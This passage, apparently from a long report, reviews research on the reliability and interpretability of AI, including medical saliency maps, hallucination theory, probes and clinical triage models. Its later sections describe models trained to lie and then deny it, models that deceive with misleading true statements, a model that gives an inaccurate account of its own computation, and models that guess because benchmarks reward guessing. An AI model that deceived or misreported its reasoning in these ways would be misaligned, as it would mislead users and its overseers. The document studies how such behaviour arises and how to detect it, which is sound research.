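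Integrated Gradients, the method that Expected Gradients extends, had mixed results. After several layers had become random, its maps still looked convincing because a viewer could make out the bird from the original photograph, largely because the method multiplies each gradient by a value from the image. But the numbers behind the maps had changed a great deal, and they no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The COVID-19 audit had some protection against this problem because the auditors tested what the maps suggested, but a doctor who sees only the coloured picture has none.

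Networks that locate people and objects in a scene, such as those in driverless cars, raise the same difficulty. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the effect of randomising weights varied between networks, so each combination of network and saliency method needs its own test.

### Clinicians who saw the explanations

An accurate map of the image areas a model relied on protects patients only if the person reading it responds correctly. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested how clinicians respond in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive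 pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with an AI prediction. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered only about two points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true benefit could be moderate, but even 7.2 points would not make up for the 11.3-point loss.

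Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations for the biased model highlighted only areas unrelated to the patient's illness, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. The study was an online survey, so clinicians might behave differently with real patients. Even so, it counts against the hope that being able to retrace a recommendation will stop clinicians from trusting it too much, which Véliz and colleagues had left as an open question.

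The result is compatible with the success of the COVID-19 audit, because auditors and clinicians use explanations differently. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only across many. An auditor can compare thousands of maps and test each suspicion, whereas a clinician sees one map at a time and has to decide about the patient.

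Explanations may also add little when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and highlighting, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

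### The same gap in more recent work

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) states, citing earlier studies, that shortcut learning also affects models for diseases other than COVID-19 and models with other designs, and that more training data does not necessarily help.

The 2026 paper *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a model that screens photographs of the retina for 15 diseases. Its AUROC was between 95% and 99% on internal tests, but in a first clinical check of 68 cases the model was right only 64.7% of the time. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, so subtracting one from the other does not show how much performance fell.

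The researchers think the main cause was that photographs of the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, which let the model benefit from memorising individual patients. When they kept each patient's photographs together, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms fell from 93% to 62%. Healthy eyes were also much more common in the clinic than in the internal test. The paper shows that internal scores can be badly misleading and that a few dozen cases from the place of use can be enough to reveal this, although it is not an audit for shortcuts.

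## Experiments on why language models state falsehoods

The medical models in those audits went wrong because of misleading patterns in their training data, but a language model can state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and fellow researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Researchers call fluent, confident falsehoods like these hallucinations.

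### How true text leads to false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains these errors without looking inside any network. Developers first train a model to give high probability to text that resembles a vast collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model is called a base model.

The explanation links two tasks, generating a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Suppose a judge sees a mixture of statements, half of them taken from true training text and half picked at random from all plausible falsehoods. Any base model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of plausible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

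rate of generated falsehoods ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − T/F − δ

Here T is the number of true statements. The model's calibration error, δ, is the gap between the total probability it gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text.

The proof covers the two ways a model can misjudge a statement. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/F and will sometimes generate the falsehood. If the model rejects a true statement, it gives that statement too little probability, and in a calibrated model most of the missing probability goes to falsehoods.

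The bound can be very tight, as in the case of a single birthday. There are 364 wrong dates, and a model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of the mixture. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model would name a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

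Pretraining tends to make the gap δ small, because if there were a gap, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together would fit the training text better. The training that makes a base model good at imitating text therefore also makes it produce some falsehoods.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that mentions it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has missed with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a sample concern people who appear only once, then about 20% of further mentions would concern people who have not appeared. A calibrated base model produces birthdays for these missing people at roughly that rate, and nearly all of those birthdays are wrong.

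The full bound subtracts corrections from the 20%, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of mentions. For a well-calibrated model, the corrections total about two percentage points with 100 million mentions, so the error rate is at least 18%. With one million mentions they total about 12 points, and the bound falls below 8%. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of the bound that did not include questions or the answer "I don't know".

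Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat errors in their training text, although Kalai and colleagues do not analyze this cause formally.

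### Why tests reward guessing

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to the rest. But such a program would be of little use for most conversations. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows a related trade-off, in which, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

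Developers train base models further before release, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this stage because the tests on which developers compete reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score even when p is 1/365.

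Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One outputs "I don't know" for the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30, gets six right and scores 76, but also makes 24 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers and an instruction that tells the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so the expected score of a guess is:

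p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − t, so a guess beats "I don't know" only when p is greater than t. The table shows expected scores under three scoring rules. (For 75% confidence the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Probability of being right | No penalty | 75% confidence required (penalty 3) | 90% confidence required (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
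| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answers "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the guessing model's score would fall from 76 to 4, while the model that abstains would keep its 70. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They want the penalty added to these main tests, because a separate test of hallucination has little influence if guessing still raises scores on the others.

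### An explanation without a trace

This account explains and predicts false statements without tracing how a model produced any particular answer. Researchers have found part of the internal mechanism behind some hallucinations, but the account doesn't depend on that finding. A hospital using the account would expect its triage chatbot to make more errors about a drug that few documents mention than about paracetamol, and could test the chatbot more heavily on such drugs.

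The result counts against blaming untruthfulness on opacity, because the proof uses only the model's output probabilities and the bound would apply equally to a base model whose every step people could follow. However, the theory predicts how often a model will be wrong about a kind of fact, so it can't tell a patient whether a particular answer is true.

One objection is that the size of the bound depends on assumptions about facts the model has not seen. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Avoiding this requires a further assumption about how probable those statements are. *Innovation* also distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the stronger claim that it does so about as often as it meets missing facts.

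The bound applies to base models, but people use chatbots that have had further training. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but later training can disturb calibration, and a badly calibrated model's error rate may fall below the bound. The theory therefore relies on its claim about tests to explain errors in finished chatbots. Kalai and colleagues support that claim with an argument about incentives and their survey of ten tests. Training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results would check the claim more directly.

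The theory also counts every falsehood equally. A wrong birthday counts as much as a wrong reassurance about a heart attack, and an answer with one false detail counts as much as an answer that is false throughout. The theory does not cover questions whose right answer depends on something the user has left out, which is a common problem in triage.

### Asking the same question several times

DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays gave the error away, because a model that knew the date would have repeated it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a general check. They sample several answers to one question and group those that mean the same thing, using a second model that judges whether one answer implies another. They then calculate how spread out the groups are:

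semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times for the maximum daily dose of a drug. Four answers give 4 grams, three give 3 grams, two give 2 grams and one gives 1 gram. The entropy is then −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.28, a warning that the model may be guessing. If all ten answers give 4 grams, the entropy is zero.

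The grouping matters because "4 g", "four grams" and "4,000 milligrams" are the same answer. A check that treated ten different wordings as ten different answers would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, and raise a false alarm.

This check needs no retraining, and the version that only counts answers needs no access to the weights. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, reports that the check consistently detected errors better than measures based on the model's confidence in individual tokens. Systems could raise their accuracy by answering only when the samples agreed. The review recommends the check as a safety gate for clinical use.

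Farquhar and colleagues tried to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that are arbitrary and so tend to change from one sample to the next. If a model has learned that a heart attack always causes chest pain, it may wrongly reassure the woman with nausea and an aching jaw in all ten samples. The entropy would then be zero, and the method would not flag the answer. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes the same point about explanations, which can be confident and low in entropy but still invalid. DeepSeek-V3's letter counts varied a little, but only between two wrong numbers, so a majority vote could not have produced the right one.

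The check can also raise false alarms. Even a good model would give varied answers to "Name a symptom of a heart attack", because the question has many correct answers.

### Removing claims until an error rate holds

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, attached a factuality guarantee to a language model's answer. Their method splits the answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those that score below a threshold. A claim counts as true if it follows from a reference source that the testers accept.

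To set the threshold, testers need calibration questions whose answers they have checked. For each question, they find the lowest threshold that would leave only true claims. Suppose an answer contains true claims with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and a false one with a score of 0.7. The threshold has to be just above 0.7, which also removes the true claim with a score of 0.4.

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the testers sort the 99 thresholds and use the 90th smallest. If the next question is like the others, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the one the testers chose. In general, for a chosen error rate α:

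P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

This holds regardless of how the network works or how poor its confidence scores are. Poor scores only make the method delete more. If the model gives a false claim its highest score, only an empty answer is safe, and an empty answer counts as a success.

The bound assumes that future questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that any of the calibration questions could equally well have been the new one. As with other test-based bounds, a distribution shift, such as a new disease or a change in medical advice, would break this assumption.

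Like those bounds, the guarantee holds only on average, so answers about rare diseases could fail far more often. To allow only one bad answer in 10,000, testers would need at least 9,999 checked questions, because the method has to delete everything if there are fewer.

Deleting claims can make an answer less safe. If a chatbot writes "this is probably muscle strain" and "call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm", and the warning has the lower score, the method may delete the warning and keep the reassurance. Deletion can also break an argument by removing a step that later steps depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore adapts the method to chains of reasoning, so that the remaining steps still form a coherent argument.

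### Error rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises guessing. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and "I don't know" scores zero, so a guess raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Overall scores run from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, on 81% of the questions it did not get right. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions.

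Models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, with an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave no full answer to about 9%. The new version left out questions that had become too easy, so the comparison with 2025 probably understates the progress.

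Fable 5.2 still guesses often. It gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on about 57% of the questions it did not get right. If each wrong answer lost nine points, a penalty that might suit medical questions, the same answers would score about −29, which is lower than the score of a model that always said "I don't know". This does not predict how Fable would score under that penalty, because it might abstain more if the instructions announced it, but it shows how much a model's rating depends on the penalty for errors.

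A model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, so a model can keep its rate low by abstaining. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is presumably too small to know most of the answers, is third at 8%.

Other results fit the trade-off between knowing more and guessing more. *The Batch*'s report *Behold Mythos!* ranked an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, first for factual recall but 15th for avoiding hallucination. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

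Models can also get easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly on every attempt. The best model, from another company, scored 92.4%. This standard is stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a model with a 99.9% chance of being right on each attempt has only about a 90% chance of being right 100 times in a row.

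### Assistants that answer news questions

A test of recall does not show how assistants handle recent events, for which they usually search the web. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is the largest study of this. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

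The EBU and BBC study is best known for finding that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, including poor sourcing, which affected 31%. EBU (2025) also reports major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of answers, and this figure is more relevant to truthfulness. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. In the full report, the EBU and BBC found improvements since an earlier BBC study but warned against comparing the two studies directly.

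The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figures are for assistants that companies have since updated or replaced, so they are not a reliable measure of current error rates.

In a smaller, more recent British study, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, and its staff judged the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the central falsehoods behind its more sensitive questions. But the models sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Semantic entropy will not reveal an outdated rule if the model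 repeats it every time.

Studies that start from known false stories also suggest progress. In September 2025, *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots gave false information in about one answer in three. In August 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) described a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard, which used false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions. Both covered subjects where falsehoods were already circulating, so neither measures the error rate in ordinary use.

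An answer can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that stated correct facts but failed on context and judgement, subtly lending credibility to conspiracy theories. Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Checking each claim separately might miss both problems.

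### Falsehoods that people ask for

In all of these studies, people wanted a true answer. Models also state falsehoods when users ask for them, and a model that writes a fake news report about a vaccine on request has not made a mistake about the facts. Anthropic reported that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did.

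Better knowledge or a reward for saying "I don't know" would not prevent a model from writing falsehoods on request. A complete trace of the model's reasoning would not prevent this by itself either, since it might show only that the model understood the request and carried it out. A trace could help a developer tell a requested falsehood from an honest error, but the developer would still have to decide which requests the model should refuse and train it to refuse them. Even then, the model's reasoning would not show that a user had asked for harmless satire and later published it as news.

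## Experiments that read what a model knows from its internals

When the triage chatbot gives a false reply, we cannot tell from the reply alone whether its network lacked the relevant information or failed to use it. Researchers have so far tried to read the information directly from a model's activations, most often with a probe.

### How researchers train a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard method. They run statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", through a language model and record the activations of one layer at the final full stop, where the model can combine information from the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, each recording is a list of 4,096 numbers. They then subtract the average list from each recording, leaving only how each statement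 differs from the average.

The probe multiplies each remaining number by a weight, adds the products and turns the sum into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights, and w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. With just two activations, 1.5 and −0.5, and weights of 2 and 1, the sum would be 2.5 and the probability about 92%. Training adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers call w a truth direction because the probe gives a statement a higher probability of being true when its activations lie further along w.

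If the probe does well on new statements, the activations must contain information that separates the true ones from the false ones. The probe may be detecting something other than truth, since it can learn a shortcut just as an X-ray model can. The language model also might not use this information when it writes a reply.

### A method that needs no labels

People can label only statements they can check, which limits what a probe can learn from labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice each, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two answers is true, so a probe that detects truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1.

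If p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, training minimises:

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first term penalises inconsistency. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5, which would be consistent but wouldn't separate true statements from false ones. If the probe gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

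Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. In a further experiment, putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed high, at 83.8%. The model's activations evidently still carried information that its answers no longer reflected.

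### Properties that coincide with truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used a larger model, LLaMA 30B, to repeat both this work and earlier work that used labels. Probes trained on labeled statements about other subjects were right about 82% of the time on scientific facts. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same kind of probe was right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53% and 60%.

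The label-free method was 50% to 57% accurate, no better than chance. Its probes had usually passed the consistency test by detecting which sentence in each pair contained "not". Burns and colleagues had included a step meant to remove such cues, but it did not work on these sentences.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training data would be enough. A probe might instead track "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists". These properties nearly coincide with truth on any set of statements that people can label with confidence. Logical consistency does not exclude them either, because the probability that a sentence has such a property and the probability that it lacks it also add up to 1. If most people believe that a heart attack always causes chest pain, a probe for common belief would classify the triage chatbot's most dangerous error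 as true.

Levinstein and Herrmann also question whether a probe's output is the model's belief. In their analogy, someone forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them or trade on them. By the same reasoning, a pattern in the activations counts as a model's belief only if the model uses it. They leave open whether language models have beliefs, which they regard as a largely empirical question.

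### Whether the signal transfers to new topics

Later results have been mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is encouraging, but it does not show that either kind of probe is reliable. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred between sets of questions that test factual recall but generally failed on other tasks. Probes for different tasks relied on almost entirely separate activations.

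Poulis and colleagues found part of the explanation by testing every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onward. But between the fourth and tenth layers it misclassified almost every negated statement, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. Layer choice cannot fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers, although of an older model.

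Probes worked best on statements that only required a model to recall facts, and much less well on those that required it to count or calculate, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. Triage decisions also combine several facts, so good results on statements about capital cities are weak evidence that probes would work on them.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on four others (the five were definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). They generally did, but they failed when a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Their AUROC there was about 55%, where 50% is chance. This failure matters in medicine, for example, because a patient may wrongly insist that a symptom is harmless and the model may agree.

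A probe trained on all the kinds, including this one, did well on each. So a general signal exists, but the researchers needed examples of the falsehoods they wanted to detect in order to find it. The signal may also contribute little to the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along the general direction, the model's performance got slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth improved it.

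### Probes as lie detectors

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In their first experiment, they instructed 31 models to lie about facts the models could state correctly. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

Then they trained models to lie without being told to. One treated every user as a woman but denied knowing anything about the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it used the feminine form. Tests like this matter because a model trained to repeat a false sentence may have come to believe it, and then it isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues found that most of the models earlier researchers had built for such tests showed little evidence of disbelieving their own false statements.

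The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers identified as honest. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

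The fourth detector, a second language model that read the first model's chain of thought, reached 82% on the models trained to lie. Its advantage was that the researchers had kept only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the model's belief. The first probe's AUROC fell from 91% to 75%, a less steep drop than in its balanced accuracy. It still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but its threshold for flagging a lie did not suit the new models.

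Small technical errors can also make a detector look better than it is. An influential earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the study's code set the threshold, and the corrected detection rate was 73.2%.

They consider it plausible that a lie detector can be one useful tool among several in an audit. They think a stronger use, supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal, with 95% probability", is far out of reach for current methods.

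Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that were not false. Even a probe that detected every falsehood would miss this kind of deception, such as a reassurance that is true but dangerous.

### Circuits for refusing, guessing and adding

A probe shows at most that information is present in a model, while circuit tracing tries to show how the model uses it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a stand-in network with 30 million features to imitate part of the model's calculations, then drew a graph of the features that contributed to a particular answer.

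The graph describes the stand-in model, so the researchers checked it by changing activations in the real model. As the real model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the model used the intermediate step.

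The same method uncovered part of the mechanism behind some hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. For Michael Batkin, an invented name, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model made up an answer.

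This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. The name had apparently been enough to suppress the refusal. Models give such answers partly because training rewards guessing. The circuit suggests that questions about obscure facts on familiar subjects are risky, so testers of the triage chatbot could ask about rare interactions of very common drugs.

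In another example, the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This account did not match the computation that the researchers had found.

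Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The stand-in also doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, because it copies that part of the calculation from the original. The examples prove only that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts.

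### A triage model that missed hazards a probe could find

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal information can be used to correct its mistakes in a task much like the triage chatbot's. The test used 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three doctors labelled all 400 cases.

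Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A probe trained on its activations had an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report the difference, 53 percentage points, as the gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

That subtraction mixes two measures. AUROC measures ranking across all possible thresholds, while sensitivity depends on a single threshold. A classifier with an AUROC of 98% could have a sensitivity of 45% if its threshold were set too high. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The best probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, compared with 70% for the model's replies, a gap of 26 points.

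Some of that gap may come from the scoring. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the model's measured sensitivity rose to 72.9%. The model still missed 39 hazards, but the problem was much smaller than the headline result suggests.

The probe's score may also be inflated. The doctor's written cases supplied 132 of the 144 hazards, and the patients' messages supplied 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that only distinguished the two sources would therefore have an AUROC of about 83%, much as X-ray models could score well by recognising the hospital. A probe on the model's first layer, where little has been computed beyond the words themselves, reached 96%. Neither fact proves that the probe used this shortcut, and its score of 98.2% is well above 83%.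 Training and testing a probe on the doctor's cases alone would help settle the question.

Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of using the internal information to improve replies. The table shows the main result of each, with the last two at the strongest settings tested.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting named medical concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
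| Raising sparse-autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first attempt used Steerling-8B, a model designed to be readable. Part of its computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, which users can turn up or down individually. Initially, it detected 51 of the 144 hazards. On the doctor's cases, adjusting the concepts related to each hazard did more harm than good, and adjusting random concepts had a similar effect, so giving parts of a model readable names does not ensure that they control its answers. Almost all the concepts stayed close to zero, so the model probably did most of its computation elsewhere.

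The second attempt used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which should be active at once. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the top 20 changed no detections. They think later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder was also weak, since they trained it on only 62,662 tokens. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) mentions autoencoders trained on tens of billions of tokens.

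For the third attempt, the researchers first checked which next words each layer of Qwen favoured. Words such as "ambulance" never ranked near the top, even when the model went on to detect the hazard. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards, and added it to one layer while the model generated new replies. In the fourth attempt, they did almost the same thing one layer later. At ordinary strength, both methods lost as many detections as they gained. At ten times that strength, the fourth gained 19 detections and lost 4, which would raise the model's sensitivity from 45% to about 56%.

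Even this modest gain is uncertain. The researchers seem to have tested the direction on the same cases they used to calculate it, and they ran out of computing time before they could compare it with a random direction at full strength. They also measured the gain only on hazardous cases, so the result does not show whether the model began to raise more false alarms.

The study is good evidence that finding information in a model does not guarantee a way to correct the model. It covers only two small models and changes made while the model is running, so it does not show that correction is impossible. Basu and colleagues suggest retraining the model, or using the probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. Such an alarm could work without changing the model's reply, but it would have to be tested separately on new patients.

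### Failures that depend on the answer format

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examines another possible source of error, the required answer format. In an earlier benchmark, 51.6% of emergency cases received too low a level of care when the answer was a choice between four letters. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave 60 cases from that benchmark to three small models. Each model answered each case twice from the same patient description, once by choosing a letter and once in its own words.

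Answering in free text instead of multiple choice raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55% to 72% but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 82% to 72%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by about seven points, which could have been chance. In multiple choice, Gemma 3 4B typically chose "see a doctor in a few weeks" when the right answer was "within 24 to 48 hours", but it got the same case right in free text. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which answer, its multiple-choice accuracy rose to 70%. Its multiple-choice errors therefore came partly from the layout of the answers rather than from poor medical judgement.

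Probes on the activations over the patient's description distinguished emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 95% to 100% in both answer formats. The results were similar partly because a language model processes text from left to right, so the answer instructions, which came after the description, could not affect those activations. The signal was weaker where the model began its answer, and in Qwen3-8B it fell to chance. It weakened about as much before free-text answers as in the other format, so the weakening alone cannot explain why the format matters.

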